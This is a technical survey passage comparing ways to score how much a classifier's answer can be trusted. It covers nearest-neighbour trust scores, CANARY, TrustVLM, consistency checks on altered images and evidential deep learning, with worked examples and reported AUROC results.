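In experiments by Corbière and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour trust score beat MSP only for the simplest network on the simplest dataset. The gain there was larger on AUPR with errors as the positive cases, which rose from 0.377 to 0.522. Corbière and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results fit the pattern Jiang and colleagues had already reported.

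The result still holds for newer networks. Shin and Kim tested the score on ImageNet classifiers, using artificially damaged photographs, artistic renditions of objects and naturally difficult photographs. For a vision transformer, the score's average AUROC was 0.826, against 0.854 for MSP. The score equalled or beat MSP in only 17 of 385 combinations of network and test set, and in the worst case its AUROC was 0.133 lower.

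The trust score looked better on excess AURC, where it equalled or beat MSP in 130 of the 385 combinations. That measure gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, so the score may be relatively good at keeping errors out of the most trusted answers.

Comparing classes seems useful, even if the resulting score doesn't beat MSP. On the same vision transformer, the nearest-neighbour trust score was the best of the purely distance-based scores, while a score based on the distance to nearby training images of any class had an AUROC of 0.494, no better than guessing.

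### Choosing where to measure distance

Distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of similarity. Suppose a "1" is a line of 20 white pixels, each with a value of 1, on a black background of zeros. Moving the line one column to the right changes 40 pixels, so the distance between the two images is √40, or 6.3. The original "1" is closer to a completely black image, at a distance of √20, or 4.5.

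Tables of measurements have a similar problem when their columns use different units. If a table records age in years and income in dollars, a difference of $100 adds more to the distance than a difference of 90 years. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for an open-source version of the method, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales. Rescaling the columns helps, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

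For neural networks, the obvious alternative is to measure distances between the network's internal features, which depend less on details such as exact position. Jiang and colleagues tried the logits, the layer before them, and that layer compressed to 20 numbers. Early in the paper they write that later layers generally work better, but in the section on images they report little difference between layers. None of the three produced a clear gain on the image datasets.

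Computing the trust score from a network's features works badly when the network hasn't separated the classes well. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, using penultimate features for the nearest-neighbour trust score. The trust score did well on four datasets but much worse than MSP on images of kidney cells and on chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia.

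In Bernhardt and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of the features, the classes were less well separated in those two datasets than in the others. Overlapping features are therefore a plausible cause, though such plots can distort distances and there were only six datasets. If features from several classes are mixed, the two nearest examples can lie at similar distances whether the answer is right or wrong. None of the other methods in the study consistently outperformed MSP either.

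Using the network's features also makes the score less independent of the network. If the network gives an image of a 1 almost the same features as the 7s in its training set, the nearest neighbours will be 7s, and the wrong answer "7" will get a high score. Measuring distances between pixels instead would avoid this error but introduce many others.

Shin and Kim found evidence that feature distances and MSP contain much of the same information. In one version of their experiments, comparing an image only with training images from its predicted class, instead of with all the training images, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone. When they combined distance with MSP, the gain was only about 0.2 points.

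### Crowding in high dimensions

When inputs have many dimensions, irrelevant differences can outweigh the relevant ones. Suppose that, based on the digit's shape alone, an image is at a distance of 1 from the nearest "7" and 2 from the nearest "1", so the answer "7" gets a score of 2. If differences in background add 100 to both squared distances, the distances become √101 and √104, or 10.05 and 10.20, and the score drops to 1.01. The image is no more ambiguous than before, but its score is now close to 1, which would be a tie, and a small random difference between two backgrounds could push it below 1.

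Corbière and colleagues suggest this effect as a possible reason for the weak results on complex datasets. Low intrinsic dimension partly protects against it by limiting irrelevant variation, but photographs of animals and vehicles vary in many more ways than handwritten digits do.

A common remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces a long list of features with a shorter one made from the directions in which the data vary most. Jiang and colleagues used it to reduce the layers to 20 numbers. This saved computation, but they reported that the score was about as good at finding errors as it was with the full layers. This is not very surprising, since the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily those that separate right answers from wrong ones.

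### Mislabelled neighbours

The filter works best on isolated mistakes. A single 7 labelled "1" will usually lie far from the real 1s, so it has a large radius and the filter removes it. But if hundreds of similar 7s are labelled "1", they lie close to one another, so their radii are small and the filter keeps them. A network trained on the same labels is likely to answer "1" for such images, and the nearest-neighbour classifier will then give the same answer.

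The open-source code has a different filter that removes training examples whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours. It can remove a small group of mislabelled 7s if correctly labelled 7s surround them, but it can't help where most nearby labels are wrong. Jiang and colleagues did not test this filter in their experiments.

Another precaution is to measure the distance to, say, the fifth-nearest example of each class instead of the nearest, so that one mislabelled neighbour has little effect. Seldon includes this option and another that averages the distances to several neighbours. Jiang and colleagues skipped the filter on the image datasets to save time. They later tried choosing a different α for those datasets by cross-validation, but it did not improve the results.

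### Storage and search

Unlike MSP, the nearest-neighbour trust score needs the training examples, or at least their features, every time it scores a new image. For MNIST, that means storing 60,000 images of 784 pixels, or about 47 million numbers. The small network with 128 hidden units has about 102,000 weights and constants. Comparing a new image with every training image takes about 47 million multiplications, more than 400 times as many as the network needs to produce its answer.

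Reducing each image to 20 numbers brings the comparison down to 1.2 million multiplications, still about 12 times as many as the network itself performs. Seldon's version builds a k-d tree for each class, which divides the examples into nested groups so that a search can skip most of them. These trees are fast in a few dimensions, but in high dimensions the search often has to examine most of the examples. Jiang and colleagues suggest approximate search, which is faster but may return a neighbour that is not quite the nearest. They did not test how this affects the score.

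Larger datasets need much more memory and searching. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and storing 768 features for each takes almost 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The search also has to cover all 1,000 classes, because any of them might be the nearest alternative. In the CamVid test, where every labelled pixel counts as a training example, Corbière and colleagues could use only a small random sample of the pixels. The missing neighbours may partly explain the poor AUROC of 0.683.

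### Far from every class

The trust score is a ratio of two distances, so it carries no information about their scale. An image that lies 0.6 from the nearest other class and 0.3 from the predicted class scores 2.0, and so does an image at distances of 60 and 30. If familiar images usually lie about 0.3 from their nearest neighbour, the second image is 100 times as far away as usual, but the score does not reflect this.

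Geometry limits how often this can happen. If an image is 30 away from the nearest example of its predicted class and 60 away from the nearest example of any other class, those two examples must be at least 30 apart. More generally, if no two training examples are more than a distance *s* apart, an image at distance *r* from its predicted class can't have a score above 1 + *s*/*r*. With *s* = 10, the limit is 1.33 at *r* = 30 and 1.01 at *r* = 1,000.

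An image extremely far from all the training data therefore gets a score close to 1, which means that the predicted class and the nearest other class are about equally far away. This is safer than MSP, which approaches certainty under the conditions of Hein and colleagues' theorem. The greater danger is at intermediate distances, where an image is far from every example compared with the usual spacing within a class, but not compared with the gaps between classes. This can happen with network features, which can form tight, widely separated classes.

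An experiment with clothing images gives some reassurance. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on both digits and clothing. The network was often about 99% confident that a shirt was an 8, but the clothing had significantly lower nearest-neighbour trust scores than the digits. Images that a separate outlier detector flagged had an average score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the others.

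Delaney and colleagues conclude that the score can serve as a good proxy for OOD detection. Their result shows that unfamiliar images often get low scores, but those images were of clothing, which is very different from digits. A difference between averages also doesn't show how many clothing images would pass a particular threshold, so some could still get high scores.

The algorithm has already measured the distances, so the missing information is easy to recover, but how best to use it is less clear. Gogulapati tested the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class on CIFAR-10. The standardised distance averaged 0.714 for wrong answers and 0.558 for right ones, so it contained some information about errors. But its AUROC was 0.822, against 0.923 for MSP, and adding it to a combination of MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881.

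To keep the two signals separate, a system could first reject any image whose nearest training example is unusually far away, then rank the rest by MSP or the nearest-neighbour trust score. This would reject the image with distances of 60 and 30 without changing the order of the remaining images.

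## Later agreement methods: deep features, second encoders and perturbed inputs

The nearest-neighbour trust score checks the network's answer against the closest training examples. Later agreement methods check it against examples that have similar features at several layers of the network, against a second image network, or against slightly altered copies of the image. Agreement with any reference is informative only if the reference makes different errors from the classifier.

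Suppose a two-class classifier and a reference each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 images. They then agree on about 820 images, and accepting only those answers lowers the error rate from 10% to about 1.2%. If they are instead both wrong on 90 images, they agree on 980, and the error rate among those is still 9.2%. The reference is equally accurate in both cases, but it helps very little when it shares most of the classifier's errors.

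Improving on MSP is even harder, because among answers with the same MSP, the reference has to agree with the right ones more often than with the wrong ones.

### Neighbours at several layers

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel introduced deep k-nearest neighbours in 2018. As Capelli and colleagues describe it, the method looks up an image's nearest training examples at several layers of the network, then bases a confidence score on how many of those examples have the predicted label.

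Suppose the network labels an image "7", and the method uses ten neighbours in each of three layers. If 4, 6 and 10 of these neighbours are 7s, only 20 of the 30 match the answer. All ten in the last layer match, so a method that used only that layer would miss the disagreement in the first two.

Earlier layers can therefore provide evidence no longer present in the last layer. But they also respond more to details such as position, so disagreement in those layers doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. The method also needs a lot of computation. Capelli and colleagues point out that activations in modern networks can easily have more than a million dimensions, which is a problem for any method based on distances.

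### Learning how much weight neighbours deserve

The nearest-neighbour trust score divides one distance by another, and the formula is the same for every dataset. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, replaced it with a learned formula called NeighborAgg:

1. For each class, find the *K* training examples nearest to the input, and turn each distance *d* into a similarity, exp(−*d*).
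2. Put these similarities together with the classifier's outputs for all the classes.
3. Train a small network on separate labelled examples to predict the true label from these numbers.
4. Use the small network's output for the class that the original classifier chose as the trust score.

With ten classes and *K* = 5, the small network would take in 50 similarities and 10 classifier outputs. It can learn how many neighbours to consider for each class and when to rely on the classifier instead. On a dataset of satellite measurements, the more weight the network gave to neighbours for a class, the less it gave to the classifier's output, with a correlation of −0.90.

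These are some of the AUROCs for misclassification detection:

| Data | Classifier | Classifier's confidence | Nearest-neighbour trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Credit-card default | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
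| CIFAR-10 | Neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

Neighbours predicted credit-card defaults poorly, and NeighborAgg gained little on that dataset. On the two image datasets, it barely improved on the nearest-neighbour trust score. That score did much better against MSP here than in Corbière and colleagues' tests, probably because MSP was weaker here. MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.837, compared with 0.915 in their experiment.

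The result of 0.991 probably arises because logistic regression can only draw straight boundaries between letters, so a network that also uses neighbours is likely to be a better classifier. NeighborAgg has an output for every class, so it could be used to classify the letters directly. When a reference is much more accurate than the classifier, using the reference's answers may be better than just rejecting the classifier's.

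Xiong and colleagues also adapted the method to look for wrong labels in a dataset by flagging those that contradict the classifier, taking the neighbours into account. They tried it on 1.3 million questions from Quora, which people had labelled as sincere or insincere. One flagged question was "What is the past tense of past tense?", which was labelled "insincere". The published examples are those with the lowest scores, so they don't show how often a flagged label is wrong.

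### The feature directions that MSP ignores

Shin and Kim looked in the penultimate features for information that MSP does not use. Their main network, a vision transformer, represents each image with 768 features. For any image, MSP changes fastest along one direction in this feature space. A small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves MSP almost unchanged.

The logits may still contain this information, since the network has 1,000 of them, enough to preserve all 768 features, but MSP reduces them to a single number. Any smooth single-number score has the same limitation, so the argument shows only that the features could contain more information about errors. Shin and Kim accept this and treat whether they do as a question for experiments.

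Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

1. Take the penultimate features of the training images that the network classified correctly. Use PCA to find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions. For the vision transformer, 256 directions remain.
2. In the remaining directions, measure the distance from the new image to the 100th-nearest of these training images in the predicted class.
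3. Convert the distance to a percentile *s*ᵣ, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther from their own class. Convert MSP in the same way to *s*ₘ, the share of those images with a lower MSP.
4. Combine the two as *S* = *w* ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*ᵣ, choosing the weight *w* that gives the best AUROC on undamaged validation images.

The percentiles are necessary because a raw distance and a softmax output have unrelated scales. The weight determines how far the distance can change MSP's ranking. Here are two images:

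| Image | *s*ₘ | *s*ᵣ | *S* with *w* = 0.95 | *S* with *w* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher MSP, unusual for its class | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.99 | −1.33 |
| Lower MSP, typical of its class | 0.35 | 0.80 | −1.01 | −0.80 |

The image with the higher MSP ranks first when the weight is 0.95, but the more typical image ranks first when it is 0.70. Shin and Kim's procedure selected weights ranging from 0.95 for the vision transformer to 0.70 for the EfficientNet-B4 network.

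CANARY measures distance only to the predicted class, because MSP already compares the classes. It therefore searches at most about 1,300 ImageNet images for each answer, while the nearest-neighbour trust score searches all 1.28 million. Shin and Kim report that CANARY needs about 0.6 gigabytes of storage and adds about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

### Why distances mostly repeat MSP

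Shin and Kim's explanation is that training pushes the classes apart in the directions that the final layer uses, so a distance in the full feature space mostly measures how well an image is separated from other classes, which MSP also measures. They call this the conditional-redundancy principle.

Their main evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which adding MSP cut the benefit of using only the predicted class from 5.6 percentage points to about 0.2. This shows that much of the benefit of choosing the right class repeats information already in MSP. The comparison doesn't directly test distances in the full space, because they removed the main feature directions first.

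Another experiment varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, and the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. This fits the idea that the main directions add nothing to MSP. The combined score is about as good without removing them, so their removal isn't what makes CANARY work. Removing them does shorten the vectors, which then take less space to store and less time to search.

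For some difficult images, it still matters which class the distance is measured to. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, adding the distance to the predicted class improved MSP's ranking for every network. Adding the distance to training images of any class made the ranking worse for the vision transformer.

### How much CANARY gains

In Shin and Kim's 385 combinations of network and test set, CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was only 0.0002. The gains were small too, as these average AUROCs show:

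| Network | Nearest-neighbour trust score | MSP | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.826 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.836 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

The biggest improvement came on artistic renditions of objects, where CANARY raised EfficientNet-B4's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.841. CANARY had almost no losses, which is impressive but partly a result of its design, because a score that gives MSP a weight of 0.95 can't usually rank answers much worse than MSP does.

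Shin and Kim tested the nearest-neighbour trust score alone but combined CANARY's distance with MSP, so the table doesn't show that CANARY's distance is better. In some tests the nearest-neighbour trust score still did better. For the Swin-B network, on photographs with simulated snow, fog and similar weather, its AUROC was 0.831, against 0.826 for CANARY and 0.820 for MSP. Combining each distance with MSP in the same way would be a fairer test.

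CANARY helps most when MSP ranks answers poorly. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same vision transformer that differed only in the final stage of training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 for one version and 0.865 for the other. CANARY raised the first by 0.08 percentage points and the second by 0.42. Developers can therefore measure MSP's AUROC on ordinary labelled images to estimate whether CANARY is worth the extra work.

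Like other feature distances, CANARY misses errors on images whose features look typical of the wrong class. Swapped training labels can also distort its scores, because it keeps the training images whose labels match the network's answers.

### A second encoder

A network with different training can provide a more independent reference. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025), Dong, Liu and colleagues use such a network to check CLIP. CLIP turns the image and each written class name into vectors, then measures the cosine similarity between the image vector and each class vector, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A softmax turns these similarities into probabilities, and the class with the highest one, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), becomes the label.

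CLIP's vectors for images and for text lie in separate regions, so some classes are easier to tell apart by comparing images with other images. Dong and colleagues give the example of a dog and a seaplane, where the gap in similarity between the right and wrong classes is 0.13 when they compare an image with class names and 0.29 when they compare it with other images.

TrustVLM runs 16 labelled images of each class through a second image encoder and averages their vectors. Its score is the MSP plus the cosine similarity between the new image's vector and the average for the class that CLIP predicted. Suppose CLIP labels a dog "seaplane" with an MSP of 0.6, and the image's similarity to the seaplane average is 0.1. The score is 0.7. A correct answer with an MSP of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.7 scores 1.2, so it ranks above the wrong answer, whereas MSP alone would rank it below.

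On ten datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, cars and satellite images, the average AUROC was 0.822 for MSP, 0.772 for the similarity alone and 0.870 for their sum. The similarity was a worse score than MSP, but adding it to MSP improved the result a lot, as one would expect from a reference that makes different errors.

The best encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. CLIP's own image encoder also helped, raising the average AUROC to 0.847. The reference can therefore come from the same network if it uses other information, here the labelled images. These images give TrustVLM an advantage over plain MSP, but TrustVLM doesn't need many of them. On the flower dataset, one image per class raised the AUROC from 0.859 to about 0.94.

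Dong and colleagues also used the class averages to change CLIP's answers. The accuracies below show how much the averages contributed:

| Dataset | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of TrustVLM | CLIP's accuracy | Accuracy with class averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.859 | 0.951 | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| Satellite images | 0.764 | 0.855 | 42.1% | 83.6% |
| Food | 0.845 | 0.885 | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Cars | 0.820 | 0.821 | 65.6% | 65.8% |

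On flowers and satellite images, the averages contained much information that CLIP lacked. On cars, they added almost nothing to the answers or the trust score. The food dataset shows that a reference can help find errors even when it hardly improves the answers.

On the flowers dataset, using the averages to change the answers lowered the AURC far more than only scoring them. TrustVLM's scoring lowered it from 0.112 to 0.077, while changing the answers lowered it to 0.0005. Across all ten datasets, changing the answers lowered the average AURC from 0.168 to 0.112, even though the AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.843.

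On the satellite images, AURC (multiplied by 1,000) fell from 355.66 to 303.79, a reduction of about 15%. The paper's headline improvement of "51.87%" is misleading because it is the difference between these two values expressed as a percentage.

The class averages also have to resemble the images that the system will see. On ImageNet-A, averages made from other ImageNet-A images raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.792. Averages made from ordinary ImageNet photographs left it slightly lower, at 0.759 instead of 0.761. (The two baselines differ slightly because the test images weren't exactly the same.)

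### Agreement with itself on altered images

Another approach makes small changes to the image and checks whether the network still gives the same answer. The idea is that if a two-degree rotation changes the answer, the answer is probably fragile. This approach needs no training examples or second network.

Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of altered images that keep the original label and 1 minus the average change in MSP. If five of six altered images keep the label and MSP changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2, or 0.89.

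They ran 201 evaluations on undamaged images, and MSP had a higher average AUROC in every group of networks:

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new final layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers with a new final layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| A mixed set of 13 networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
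| Ensembles that share all but the final layer | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

For the pretrained convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as MSP.

The extra passes were more useful for averaging than for measuring agreement. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh also averaged the predictions for flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. The confidence of this average had an AUROC of 0.939, better than MSP's 0.920. On the mixed set of networks, it only equalled MSP.

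### Label flips and the logit margin

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that helps explain the poor results. Let γ be the logit margin of the original image, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when someone alters the image. If the label changes, then

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For another class to overtake the predicted one, the gap between their logits must close, so the sizes of the changes in those two logits must add up to at least γ. The sum of two numbers *a* and *b* is at most √2 times √(*a*² + *b*²), and changes in the other logits can only increase ‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ must be at least γ/√2.

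In the earlier example, the logits were 5 for "7" and 3 for "1", so the margin was 2. The label can't change unless ‖Δ‖ is at least 2/√2, or about 1.41. A change of that size makes the two logits equal if it lowers the logit for "7" by 1 and raises the logit for "1" by 1.

Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The margin is already available from the original image, so consistency can add information only if, among answers with the same original logits, the logits move differently for right answers than for wrong ones.

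To test this, Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar margins and used the size of the movement to predict errors within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. Among answers with an MSP of at least 0.9, the share of altered images that kept the label had an AUROC of 0.508. On undamaged images, then, the altered copies mostly measure the margin, but more slowly and with more noise.

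Kalita and Singh also used the inequality to set a practical cutoff for the margin. They calculated √2 times the largest ‖Δ‖ for each of 1,000 unlabelled images and put the cutoff near the 95th percentile of these values. If a new image comes from the same population, there is at most a 5% chance that its margin exceeds the cutoff and one of the six changes still flips its label. Checking the margin takes only one forward pass.

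This held in all 84 runs, and the highest observed rate was 0.3%. The cutoff accepted the answers for 23% of images, and 98.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The high accuracy comes from accepting answers with large margins, not from the guarantee, which covers only stability under the six changes.

### When confidence itself is misleading

On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, consistency had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin. Blurring was the most useful change, with an AUROC of 0.878 by itself, against 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Right and wrong answers with similar logits can then respond differently, which they hardly did on undamaged images.

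This advantage is hard to use without knowing what kind of damage to expect. When the photographs themselves were blurred, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. Across all 19 kinds of damage, its AUROC was 0.828, slightly below MSP's 0.835.

Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. On noisy images, adding consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13 when they trained the model on labelled examples of the same kind of noise, but by only 0.002 when they trained it on other types of damage, such as blur and simulated weather.

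Consistency also helped against deliberate attacks, which had made MSP worse than chance. With changes of at most 2/255 to each pixel, it separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Measuring how far the penultimate features moved under the same six changes gave a higher AUROC, 0.91.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to make the wrong answer stable. Kalita and Singh tested this on four networks with changes of up to 4/255:

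| Attacker's emphasis on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC for detecting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| Strong | 6% | 0.09 |

A strong emphasis on stability defeated the detector but made most attacks fail. The moderate setting is more worrying because most attacks still succeeded and the detector became much weaker. Other attacks might balance success and evasion better, and Kalita and Singh do not claim that the method is secure.

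### Stable but wrong

Small changes to an image can't reveal an error that the network makes consistently. Kalita and Singh trained the final layer of a network on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the usual bird and cat images. It recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but on average its label for each one stayed the same under 82% of the small changes. The same network, with the same gap in its training, classified the altered images.

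The problem also affects models that generate text, for which researchers often measure agreement by asking the same question several times. *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (Yu, Niu and He, 2026) tested 20 models on numerical questions about videos. With half the answers accepted, repeated agreement alone rejected only 1.3% of stable but wrong answers and kept 99% of correct ones. A score that also used changes to the numbers given in the question rejected 41% of the stable but wrong answers but kept 73% of the correct ones.

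## Subjective-logic opinions and evidential networks

A confidence of 0.5 can mean that an image could equally well be a 7 or a 1, or that the network has no basis for any answer. Subjective logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain evidence that Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, distinguishes these cases by representing uncertainty as a separate number. It extends Dempster–Shafer theory, an older framework that also leaves some belief unassigned when evidence is lacking.

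Researchers have applied subjective logic to neural networks in two ways. Some train a network to output an opinion about each image. Others count the outcomes of a trained network's past answers and convert the counts into opinions.

### From counted evidence to an opinion

An opinion about a statement such as "this answer is right" has three parts that sum to one: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. It also has a base rate *a*, the probability that the statement has before any evidence comes in. If *r* observations support the statement and *s* contradict it, then

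*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

The prior weight *W* controls how fast evidence replaces uncertainty, and its usual value for a yes-or-no statement is 2. To reduce an opinion to one number, the projected probability divides the uncertainty according to the base rate: *P* = *b* + *au*. Here are four opinions with a base rate of 0.5:

| For | Against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
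|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10/22 | 10/22 | 2/22 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 98 | 2 | 98/102 | 2/102 | 2/102 | 0.97 |

The first is the vacuous opinion, which has no evidence behind it. The second has the same projected probability, but 20 observations support it.

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of the unknown probability *p* is. Its height at *p* is proportional to

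*p*^(*r* + *aW* − 1) · (1 − *p*)^(*s* + (1 − *a*)*W* − 1).

With no observations, a base rate of 0.5 and *W* = 2, both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. With ten observations on each side, the curve peaks at 0.5, and about 95% of the area under it lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

The base rate matters most when evidence is scarce. For the statement "this digit is a 7", a base rate of 0.1 makes more sense than 0.5, because there are ten digits. The vacuous opinion then projects to 0.1, while the opinion with ten observations on each side still projects to 0.46.

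Uncertainty depends only on the amount of evidence, so conflict within the evidence doesn't raise it. With 1,000 observations for a statement and 1,000 against, the uncertainty is 0.001, although the projected probability that the statement is true is only 0.5. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a shortage of evidence "vacuity" and conflict "dissonance". Accepting an answer therefore requires a high projected probability as well as low uncertainty.

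### More than two classes

With *K* classes, an opinion has a belief for each class and a single uncertainty for all of them. The Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta distribution and describes how plausible each possible list of *K* class probabilities is. Its parameters are αₖ = *e*ₖ + *a*ₖ*W*, where *e*ₖ is the evidence for class *k*.

Evidential networks normally use a prior weight equal to the number of classes, *K*, and a base rate of 1/*K* for each class, so αₖ = *e*ₖ + 1. If the evidence for the classes "7", "1" and "9" is (7, 1, 1), the parameters are (8, 2, 2), which sum to *S* = 12. The beliefs are then 7/12, 1/12 and 1/12, the uncertainty is 3/12, or 0.25, and the projected probabilities are 8/12, 2/12 and 2/12.

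The uncertainty of 0.25 depends partly on the choice of *W*. With a prior weight of 2, the same evidence would give an uncertainty of 2/11, or about 0.18. If *W* is set to the number of classes, a network with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 units of evidence to bring its uncertainty down to one half. Gao and colleagues note that subjective logic does not require this setting, and they describe a variant, R-EDL, in which *W* is tuned.

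### A network that outputs evidence

Evidential deep learning for classification began with *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018). The paper replaces the softmax in an ordinary network with a function that can't produce negative numbers, such as a ReLU. The outputs are the evidence for each class, and the formulas above turn them into an opinion in a single forward pass.

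The network learns in training how much evidence to output, so the meaning of this number depends on the loss. It is not a count of anything, and an output of 7 for the class "7" does not mean that the network has found seven similar training images.

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses and chose squared error, because the other two produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results. Let *y*ₖ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and let *p̂*ₖ = αₖ/*S* be the projected probability. The loss for one image is

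Σₖ [(*y*ₖ − *p̂*ₖ)² + *p̂*ₖ(1 − *p̂*ₖ)/(*S* + 1)].

The first term is small when the probabilities match the label. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as total evidence grows. For evidence of (7, 1, 1) and the label "7", the terms are 0.167 and 0.038. If the evidence for "7" rises to 17, the terms fall to 0.050 and 0.014.

A network trained with this loss can still produce some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. A 6 can contain the same circle, but if the training set has few such 6s, weakening the response to circles may increase the loss on the 0s more than it reduces the loss on the 6s. The network then continues to produce evidence for 0 when given such a 6.

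They therefore add a penalty for unsupported evidence. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the penalty ignores evidence for the labelled class and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the remaining evidence is from zero. In the example, it compares a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 2, 2) to the flat distribution (1, 1, 1), which gives 0.32. This is more than the total squared-error loss of 0.205, so at full weight the penalty strongly pushes the network to remove the evidence for "1" and "9". The weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so the network has time to learn the classes first.

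Sensoy and colleagues hoped that total evidence would shrink to zero for any image the network could not classify correctly. They illustrated this by rotating an image of the digit "1", much as Gal and Ghahramani had done for dropout. An ordinary network labelled it "2" between 60 and 100 degrees and "5" between 110 and 130, with high softmax confidence. The evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees and its uncertainty rose. They also reported that their method far outperformed the Bayesian networks of the time at recognising unfamiliar inputs and at resisting images altered to cause errors.

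Later tests on unfamiliar inputs were less favourable. The penalty applies only to training images, so the method does not force the evidence to be low for an unfamiliar image such as a boot. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that the original method lowers confidence for difficult images near a class boundary but can remain highly confident on unfamiliar ones. Several later versions therefore add unfamiliar images to the training data, which helps only if those images resemble the ones the network will receive in use.

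### Labels don't include an amount of evidence

A training label gives the class of an image but not how much evidence a network should have for that class. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a loss function can make up for the missing information.

They first define a faithful answer. If we drew many new training sets of the same size and trained an ordinary network on each, the spread of the networks' predictions for a given input would show how much uncertainty comes from having limited data. An evidential network's distribution should resemble that spread.

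Some evidential losses compare only the mean of the distribution with the label. With two classes, parameters of (7, 3) and (700, 300) both give a mean of 0.7 for the first class, so they have the same loss. The first pair represents eight units of evidence and the second 998, but training does not favor either. R-EDL has this problem too, because it drops the variance term and scores only the projected probability.

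Other losses, including the one Sensoy and colleagues chose, score every possible probability and average the scores. These losses favour infinite evidence. Suppose 70% of the people who write a certain stroke mean 7 and 30% mean 1, and the network's projected probabilities are correct at 0.7 and 0.3. The first term of the squared-error loss can't get any lower. The variance term is 0.42/(*S* + 1), which is 0.038 when *S* is 10 and 0.0004 when *S* is 1,000. The network can therefore always lower its loss by outputting more evidence, even if it was trained on only a handful of such strokes. Jürgens and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible network, a distribution that has collapsed to a single point minimises any loss of this kind if the underlying loss is convex.

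A penalty on low uncertainty prevents the collapse, but it doesn't provide the missing information. Jürgens and colleagues show that the strength of the penalty fixes the total uncertainty across the training images, and training only affects how that total is distributed. There is no reason for the total to match the spread they defined.

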